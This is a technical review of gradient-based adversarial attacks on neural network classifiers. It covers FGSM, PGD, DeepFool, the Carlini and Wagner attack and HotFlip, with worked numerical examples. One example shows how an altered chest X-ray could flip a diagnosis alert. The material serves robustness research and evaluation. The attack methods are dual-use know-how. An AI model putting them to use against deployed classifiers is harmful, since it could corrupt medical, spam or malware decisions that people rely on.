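# Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Classifiers and the Exposure of Systems That Rely on Them

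## Classifiers, gradients and what an attacker can change

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its answers depend on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using labelled examples until the program classifies most of them correctly. These classifiers filter email, screen payments and read medical images.

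An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person would still give the original answer. The alteration, or perturbation, can be too faint to see. An attacker who can read the network's weights usually finds it by using the gradient to work out which input values to raise and which to lower. In the laboratory, such attacks often succeed on nearly every input, but there are few recorded cases of their use against deployed systems. Judging how exposed those systems are requires knowing exactly what a classifier computes and which parts of the process an attacker can reach.

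### Scores, probabilities and loss

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the much-used MNIST collection, gives 784 brightness values; a colour picture gives three values per pixel. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), and most software divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and bends the results with a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer puts out one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

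$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier gives scores of 3, 1 and 0 to "normal", "pneumonia" and "other finding". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs "normal".

The loss measures how wrong this output is for a given label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that label: $L = -\ln p_y$. If the X-ray really is normal, the loss is 0.17. If the scores shifted to 1.5, 2 and 0, the probability of "normal" would drop to 0.35, the loss would rise to 1.05, and the answer would become "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.57.

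These probabilities are less trustworthy than the word suggests, because training shapes them only where there are training examples. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, put online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues pointed out that very little constrains a classifier's output in regions of the input space with almost no data. A classifier may assign a probability of 0.99 to an input there, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

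### Two gradients

Training and attack use the same loss and differentiate it with respect to different things. In training, the inputs stay fixed and the weights $\theta$ move downhill in small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$$

In an attack the weights stay fixed and the input $x$ moves uphill:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \nabla_x L$$

The second gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the input gradient: one rate of change for every pixel value. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, yields it at little extra cost. With softmax and cross-entropy it has a readable form,

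$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the X-ray above, the coefficients are about −0.16 for "normal", +0.11 for "pneumonia" and +0.04 for "other finding". A step along the gradient therefore pushes the true class down and lifts its rivals, the strongest rival most.

For a linear classifier, whose score is just a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, whatever the input. Biggio and colleagues tried this on a detector of malicious PDF files that worked from keyword counts. Their attack kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword, and as few as 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past the linear detector. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the attacker has to recompute it along the way. For a network with one hidden layer and an output $g$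 between 0 and 1, they derived

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ the weight from input $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ the weight from that unit to the output. When $g$ is 0.999, the factor $g(1-g)$ is about 0.001 and the gradient almost vanishes. On the PDF task this flatness stalled the plain attack for most malicious files, and the neural networks looked much more robust than the linear detector. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones got the attack moving again. The networks had merely been hard to search.

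### The search and its budget

An attacker who could change the input without limit would have no problem to solve: replace the picture of a healthy lung with a picture of a diseased one. The interesting case has a limit, the budget $\varepsilon$, and the attack becomes a constrained search for a perturbation $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

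The last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in this search, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

The double bars stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure matters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents attacks for three of them. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $L_0$ is the number of values that change at all. Take a patch of nine grey pixels, all at brightness 120, and alter it in two ways:

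| Change to the patch (in brightness levels) | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pixels go from 120 to 128 | 8 | 24 | 9 |
| The centre pixel goes from 120 to 144 | 24 | 24 | 1 |

The two changes are equally large under $L_2$. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8 allows only the first, while an $L_0$ limit of 1 allows only the second. Attacks can succeed even under a very tight $L_0$ limit. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe how Su and colleagues fooled three networks on 71% of the test images by changing one pixel in each.

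A common budget for colour photographs is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under $L_\infty$. That is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image can change by 8 levels at once.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", shows how much an attack gains by searching for a perturbation instead of adding random noise. One of the digit classifiers in the paper had a test error of 1.54%. Perturbations tailored to that classifier, with an average size of 0.065 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale (about 17 brightness levels), reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as strong, caused it to misclassify 4.3%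 of them.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. This is a good measure of a classifier's sensitivity, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, argue that it is the wrong test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first error and will use the whole perturbation budget to make the classifier confidently wrong. An input that only just crosses the boundary fails once the operator slightly adjusts the decision threshold.

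The formula uses the budget as a proxy for a person's judgement of the image, and that proxy can fail. Biggio and colleagues made a classifier mistake a "3" for a "7" with a budget of 5,000 grey levels in total, about 6 per pixel on average. The plain attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7. With the extra term that pulls the image towards genuine examples, the attack produced a blend of the two digits under the same budget, and it is not obvious that a person would still call it a 3.

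### The attacker's choices

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class and raises the loss for the true label. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class and lowers the loss for that class. The terminology can differ in older security papers. Biggio and Roli, for example, call these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", and use "targeted" only for attacks on particular users or samples.

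Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) separates black-box attackers who see a score for every class from those who see only the winning label. Black-box attackers can still use gradients by training a surrogate model, attacking that, and hoping the result transfers to the real target. In the PDF experiments, attacks using a surrogate trained on 100 files, a fifth of the original training set, worked almost as well as attacks using the detector's own weights. Black-box attackers also know more than the term suggests. As Biggio and Roli note, anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what the training pictures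 showed.

NIST, the US standards institute, also distinguishes attacks by timing in its taxonomy (2025). Evasion attacks, such as adversarial examples, alter the inputs to a finished model when it is used. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the model beforehand. They require different access and different defences, and have their own literature.

Researchers score an attack by comparing the classifier's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right, with its robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Robust accuracy cannot be interpreted without knowing the attack and the budget, and even then it is only an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against an increasing budget, because the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs may be less accurate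 than another once the perturbations reach a certain size.

Medical studies often instead report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If three patients with a disease score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. An attack can lower the AUROC to 0, where every sick patient scores below every healthy one.

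### From a wrong class to a wrong decision

A classifier's wrong label causes harm only when a person or an automated system acts on it. A cognitive system interprets images, text or speech with a learned model and uses the result in a decision. It is also a decision-support system if its output informs or triggers a decision by a person or a rule, such as a diagnosis or a payment. NIST noted in March 2025 that predictive models, which include classifiers, still made up most industrial uses of AI.

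With the X-ray figures from above and a rule that raises an alert when "pneumonia" passes 0.5, the chain looks like this:

> original X-ray → classifier: pneumonia 0.11 → decision: no alert
>
> altered X-ray → classifier: pneumonia 0.57 → decision: alert

The attacker has changed only the input. The weights and the rule are the same in both lines. Because the input determines the scores and the scores determine the decision, whoever controls the input can control the decision, within the limits of what the search can find, without breaking into the hospital's servers. In a 2020 advisory, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, treated influence over the input as the only essential form of access.

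An attacker has less control over the outcome when a radiologist also looks at the image, when the rule also requires a fever, or when outsiders cannot alter the image between the scanner and the classifier. Testing the classifier alone cannot show whether these safeguards help in practice, because that depends on the whole system.

### Early history

The first targets were spam filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so spammers learned to pad their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek named this the good word attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) formalized the spammer's problem in *Adversarial Classification*. In their model, each change to a message reduces the spammer's payoff. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the filter's threshold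 with the smallest reduction, and makes them only if the gain exceeds that reduction. The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely, an assumption Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped in *Adversarial Learning*. Given one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, their algorithm estimates the weights of a linear filter with continuous features using only test messages. The number of messages it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

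Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear PDF malware detector in 2013 and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. The rate was low because the attack was a weak one, suited to linear classifiers. That same year, Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used gradient descent instead and evaded nonlinear classifiers too. Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based perturbations independently, while studying what image networks had learned. They found that perturbations averaging 0.0065 per pixel, less than two brightness levels, made the image network AlexNet label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". They had expected that changing a label would take visible changes to the object or its background. Depth did not explain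 the vulnerability, since on handwritten digits one of their linear classifiers could be defeated with perturbations averaging 0.062 per pixel, close to the 0.058 and 0.065 needed against two networks with hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed that linear classifiers have the same problem, although the result was commonly read as a flaw in deep networks.

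### Kinds of evidence

Research since then has used different methods to answer different questions. Experiments with full access to a model establish whether a damaging perturbation of an image, text or sound exists within a given budget. Mathematical analysis, checked by experiments, seeks to explain why such perturbations exist. Work on medical data tests whether diagnostic classifiers share the weakness, and experiments without access to the model measure how much an attacker can do with less knowledge or with physical objects. Only studies with people can show whether a clinician notices the altered image or follows the wrong advice. Tests of defences measure how much protection remains once the attacker knows about the defence. Evidence of how often anyone attempts such an attack outside the laboratory has to come from deployed systems, through incident records, surveys of the organisations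 that run them, and the rules that regulators have written.

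## Experiments with full access: image classifiers

The input gradient is reliable only near the image where the attacker computed it. FGSM still takes one large step, despite the resulting error, while PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack instead search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

### One step: FGSM

Close to an image $x$, a straight-line approximation describes the loss well:

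$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

The attacker cannot change the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so the best choice is to move every value the full distance $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

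Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced this method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Pixels with little influence on the loss change as much as pixels with a lot, because the $L_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel. The $L_2$ norm counts the changes to all pixels, so under an $L_2$ limit the best step is proportional to the gradient itself. Akhtar and Mian list this variant as the Fast Gradient $L_2$ method. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen class and subtracts the step.

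A model with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$, and the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the two-class version of softmax, turns the score into the probability of class A. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the probability is 0.69, so the model predicts A. If A is correct, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and its gradient is −(1 − 0.69) times the weights, or (−0.62, 0.93, −0.31). With ε = 0.2, FGSM lowers the first and third inputs by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. The new input is (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and its score is 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.4, which lowers the probability of A to 0.40 and changes the prediction to B.

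The score fell by 0.2 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 1.2, and no other change within the budget lowers it more. There are eight ways to move all three inputs by exactly 0.2, and only this one takes the score below zero. A random perturbation would match it only by chance, and that chance is much smaller with thousands of pixels.

The straight-line formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.37 here, but it actually rises by 0.54. The direction is still right, because in this model a lower score always means a higher loss. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression and only approximate for deeper networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

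Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which they altered using FGSM with ε = 0.007 against GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An overview for radiologists, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the result, in which GoogLeNet assigned 57.7% to "panda" before the change and 99.3% to "gibbon" after it, though a person could see no difference. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change exists only in the 32-bit numbers that go into the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would therefore restore the original.

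The larger tests in the same paper used bigger budgets. With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST digits, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, which has hidden layers, misclassified 89.4%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was higher, at 97.6% against 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed pixel values. On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 allows each pixel to change by about 64 of the 255 brightness levels, which is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily.

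A larger budget does not always make a single-step attack much more effective. According to Akhtar and Mian, FGSM produced error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels, including some images the network would have misclassified without the attack. This is probably because the gradient at the original image stops being a useful guide well before the step reaches 32 levels.

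### Many steps: PGD

The obvious remedy is to stop along the way and look again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, replaced the one large step with several small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made the result, PGD, the standard attack for testing classifiers. It works like this:

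1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ along its sign.
3. Project back: pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to exactly ε, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

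$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

On the three-input model with ε = 0.2 and $\alpha$ = 0.05, a run that starts from the random offset (0.10, 0.00, −0.15) goes as follows:

| Step | Perturbation after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0.10, 0.00, −0.15) | 0.85 |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05, −0.20) | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.00, 0.10, −0.20) | 0.30 |
| 3 | (−0.05, 0.15, −0.20) | 0.05 |
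| 4 | (−0.10, 0.20, −0.20) | −0.20 |
| 5 | (−0.15, 0.20, −0.20) | −0.30 |
| 6 | (−0.20, 0.20, −0.20) | −0.40 |

At step 2 the third input would have moved to −0.25, but the projection returned it to −0.20. Six gradient computations led to the same point that FGSM reached with one. On a linear model the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so recomputing it gives the attacker no new information.

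Now bend the model by adding one term:

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 25\,(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.2)$$

The new term and its slopes are zero at the original input, so the score is still 0.8 and the gradient is unchanged. FGSM therefore perturbs the input as before. At the perturbed input, the new term adds 1.0 to the score, bringing it to 0.6, and the model still classifies the input as A, with probability 0.65.

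PGD succeeds with the same budget with which FGSM failed. For simplicity, it starts from the original input. Its first two steps go in the same direction as FGSM's and bring the second input to 0.3. At that point, the slope of the score with respect to the first input is 2 − 25 × 0.1 = −0.5, down from +2 at the start. Lowering the first input now helps class A, so PGD raises it instead. After eight steps, the input is (0.7, 0.4, 0.2), the score is −0.6, and the probability of A is 0.35.

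The bent model also shows why random starts help. A run that begins at the offset (−0.15, −0.10, 0) ends in a different corner, at (0.3, 0.0, 0.2), with a score of −0.2. The model is still wrong there, but less confident, and no small step from that corner strengthens the attack. An attacker can't tell in advance which starting point leads to the better corner, so attackers usually run PGD several times from random starts and keep the result with the highest loss.

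How much this matters on real networks is clear from the 2018 conference version, in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) attacked two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, one ten times as wide as the other, with a budget of 8 brightness levels. PGD used steps of 2 levels. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Test images | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 95.2% |
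| FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Small random move, then FGSM | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The wide network withstood FGSM on a third of the images almost entirely because the attack is weak, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's resistance. Adding a small random move before the single step lowers accuracy by about eight more points, which suggests that the gradient exactly at the original image is an especially poor guide. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, FGSM left a large undefended network with 3.9% accuracy, and 40 steps of PGD left it with 0%.

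The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and a search that climbs by small steps can get stuck at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from each collection. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget. But the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers, so an attacker can use nearly any run.

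They also conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find much better perturbations than PGD does. They acknowledge that isolated peaks with a much higher loss could exist and that random restarts would miss them. The evidence is also limited to two small image collections and a handful of images.

### The smallest change: DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. For a linear classifier, the exact solution under $L_2$ is to move straight towards the boundary between the classes, by $-\frac{s}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$. In the three-input linear model that is −(0.8/14) × (2, −3, 1), or about (−0.11, 0.17, −0.06), a move of length 0.21 that brings the score to zero. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current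 image, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. With many classes, it calculates the distance to each rival class and moves towards the closest. This usually takes fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet the perturbations averaged 0.19% of the size of the image, measured in $L_2$, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison is a little unfair to FGSM, which had to use one ε for the whole collection, large enough to fool 90% of the images. But on some collections no ε, however large, let FGSM fool the network on every image, which fits the ImageNet result above. DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

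### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner took more care over the search itself. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* they look for a small perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class $t$, and put both wishes into one quantity to minimise:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a margin loss, which measures how far class $t$ is from winning:

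$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The $z_i$ are the logits, the scores before softmax. In the chest X-ray example, "normal" scores 3 and "pneumonia" 1, so with "pneumonia" as the target the margin loss starts at 2. With $\kappa$ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum of zero once the score of "pneumonia" matches that of "normal". More confidence doesn't lower the loss any further, so the search can then focus on shrinking the perturbation. With $\kappa$ = 1, the loss would keep falling until "pneumonia" led by 1, which is useful to an attacker who wants a safety margin.

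The margin loss uses logits because probabilities suffer from the same flatness that stalled the plain attack on the PDF detectors. If the true class's logit leads the target's by 14, the target's probability is about 0.8 in a million, and closing the gap by 1 raises it to only about 2.3 in a million. A loss based on that probability barely changes, while the margin loss drops by 1. To get a search on the probability moving at all, $c$ has to be huge. Once the image has moved away from its starting point, the slope grows exponentially, the loss term multiplied by the huge $c$ outweighs the size term, and the search moves quickly in whatever direction works first. For one probability-based loss, the constant that worked was a million on average.

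Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on MNIST, with target classes picked at random. Attacks using the margin between logits produced the target class for every image. Attacks using the same margin computed on probabilities succeeded for 44% of images. Attacks using cross-entropy, as most earlier work had, also succeeded every time, but their perturbations were about a quarter larger than those from the logit margin.

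The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to causing a misclassification relative to keeping the perturbation small. In the MNIST tests, the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always worked but made larger changes than necessary. The attack therefore uses 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest $c$ that succeeds, each with up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method. This takes much more computation than FGSM, though no attack in the paper took more than a few minutes per image.

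There remains the requirement that every pixel value lie between 0 and 1. PGD clips values that leave the range, but clipping changes the input behind the back of an optimiser like Adam, which keeps a running memory of earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner avoid this with a change of variables. They write each pixel value as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

and search over $w_i$, which can be any number. A $w_i$ of 0 gives a mid-grey of 0.5, 2 gives 0.98, −2 gives 0.02, and no value of $w_i$ gives a brightness outside the range. It is an elegant trick, but it does not explain why the attack finds smaller changes. In their comparison, plain clipping with the same margin loss gave perturbations of practically the same size (3.41 on average, against 3.47). The choice of loss mattered far more.

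The attack has to be modified for the other two measures of size, $L_\infty$ and $L_0$. Under $L_\infty$, only the largest entry of the perturbation counts, so gradient descent reduces that entry until another becomes the largest, and the search alternates between them. The attack instead penalises every entry above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever it succeeds. $L_0$ has no usable gradient, so the attack starts with every pixel free to change, runs the $L_2$ version, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer reach the target.

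The comparison on ImageNet used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, then a leading network, classified correctly. Each cell gives the success rate and the average largest change to any pixel value, on the 0-to-1 scale, for the successful attacks:

| $L_\infty$ attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
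| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

If any wrong class will do, a single step of one brightness level (0.004) is enough for every image, provided the attacker tunes ε to each one, as the researchers did here. With a fixed ε, FGSM did much worse on ImageNet, producing error rates of 63 to 69%. The Carlini and Wagner attack's extra computation is useful when the attacker wants a specific wrong class, because that attack always produced the chosen class and FGSM almost never does.

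Under $L_2$, the attack also beat DeepFool on the same network, with an average perturbation of 0.32 compared with DeepFool's 0.91. DeepFool's estimate of the smallest change was therefore nearly three times too large, and there is no particular reason to think the newer figure is the true minimum either. Under $L_0$, changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels was enough to produce any wrong class, and changing about 410 was enough to produce a randomly chosen target class.

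Image files store brightness in whole levels, so saving an image can erase perturbations this small. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result to whole levels and, where the rounding spoiled the attack, always managed to repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. For ImageNet, they report that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any label the attacker wants. Unlike the original panda perturbation, such a change survives when the attacker saves the picture in a lossless format.

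### Measuring newer models

The networks in these papers are convolutional networks from 2014 to 2017, but the attacks do not depend on that design. They need only class scores that change smoothly enough with the pixel values to have a gradient. A vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, has such scores. So does an image-text model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, since the similarity between picture and text is itself a score. An attacker can run PGD on either model with the same formula. However, the success rates on the older networks do not show how small a budget is enough to fool these models.

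Much of the current measurement concerns models trained to resist attack, because attacks had already reduced the accuracy of undefended models to almost zero in 2017. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 13 such resistant models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used sets of attacks that, like DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the set found. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε, so a single round of attacks gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget that Biggio and Roli recommended.

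The ranking of two models by robust accuracy can reverse when the perturbation budget changes. Suppose that five images need perturbations of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 brightness levels to be misclassified by one model, and 5 levels each by another. At a budget of 4 levels, the first model's robust accuracy is 40% and the second's is 100%. At 8 levels, the first model's is 20% and the second's is 0%.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. When Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation budget around the one RobustBench uses, nearly every model changed rank. Under $L_2$, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five positions, and under $L_\infty$ all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two.

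They also compared their sets with AutoAttack while controlling the number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Under $L_2$, their set was at least as close to the best known result on 12 of the 13 models with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under $L_1$, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values, their set achieved this on 8 of the 13 models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. More searching therefore still finds smaller perturbations on models built to withstand them. Evaluators now combine several attacks because each misses some images that another catches, so the 2017 hope that one gradient attack would be good enough for all purposes has not been met in practice.

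### From a failure to an attack

A successful white-box attack proves that the classifier fails on at least one input within the perturbation budget, and anyone with the model can confirm this by running that input. If an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed. Only a mathematical proof that covers every perturbation within the budget can rule this out, and such proofs are much harder to produce than attacks.

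A loose budget can make such a failure meaningless. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker allowed to change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. Some of their altered digits, made under a generous $L_2$ budget, would confuse people too. This objection doesn't apply to the ImageNet results, where pixel values changed by only one or two brightness levels.

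The researchers in these experiments already had the weights on their own machines, knew exactly how the software prepared each image, and passed the prepared values directly to the network, so the experiments did not test whether an attacker could obtain this access. Carlini and Wagner justify assuming full access by pointing to surrogate models, but that depends on attacks transferring from the surrogate to the target, which needs its own experiments. Full access is realistic without a surrogate when a company builds its product on a model that anyone can download, but much less so when the weights are stored on a hospital's server.

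An attacker also has to get the perturbation to the network intact. A deployed classifier typically crops, resizes and rescales a file or camera image before passing it to the network. A perturbation of one brightness level that works when applied directly to the network's input may not survive lossy compression, and is even less likely to survive being printed and photographed. An attacker who knows these steps can include some of them in the gradient computation, but still needs a way to present the altered image to the system.

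## Experiments with full access: text classifiers

Before a text reaches the network, software splits it into tokens (characters, words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The computation after that is smooth, so an attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient for each embedding, just as for pixel values. A small step along the gradient makes a pixel slightly brighter or darker, but it moves an embedding to a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text.

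One workaround is to take the gradient step anyway and then pick the nearest real word. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, did this with FGSM-style steps on short Yelp reviews. Their classifier correctly labelled 96.8% of the original reviews as positive or negative. The attack lowered its accuracy to 73%, but produced what Xu and colleagues call word salad. The altered reviews shared hardly any wording with the originals, with a BLEU score of 2.7 on a scale of overlap from 0 to 100.

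The other obstacle is that a small edit can change what a text means. Changing every pixel by one brightness level will not turn a panda into a gibbon, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Limiting the number of changed tokens therefore does little to ensure that a person would still give the original answer. For example, a sentiment classifier should change its answer if an attack replaces "good" with "bad".

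### Swapping characters: HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided the points between tokens by using the gradient only to compare complete swaps. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every symbol in the alphabet: 1 for the symbol that is there and 0 for all the others. Swapping symbol $a$ for symbol $b$ at position $i$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. By the same straight-line approximation that FGSM uses, the loss changes by about

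$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

Suppose the derivatives of the loss at the last letter of "mood" are −0.2 for d, 0.1 for t and 0.9 for P. Changing the d to a t should raise the loss by about 0.3, and changing it to a P by about 1.1. One backward pass yields the derivatives for every symbol at every position, including symbols not in the text. A 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character swaps. Trying them all would take 13,800 forward passes, while HotFlip ranks them after one forward and one backward pass.

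A swap is a large step, so the estimate is rough, and HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap, much as PGD does. It also uses beam search, which keeps the 10 most promising partly altered texts, extends each by another swap, and then keeps the 10 with the highest total estimated gains. A greedy search, which keeps only one text at each stage, was less effective, especially at producing confident errors. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps because it shifts all the later letters of the word.

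Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a network on 120,000 news items from AG News, a standard collection, to read each item character by character and classify it as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. One test item reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled it World with a probability of 57%. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labelled it Sci/Tech with a probability of 95%. HotFlip also changed the label of a story about British politics, which the classifier had been more confident about. Changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved it from World at 75% to Business at 94%.

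HotFlip usually had to change more than one letter to fool the classifier. When it could change up to 10% of a text's characters, it succeeded on more than 90% of texts, even if success required the classifier to give the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text.

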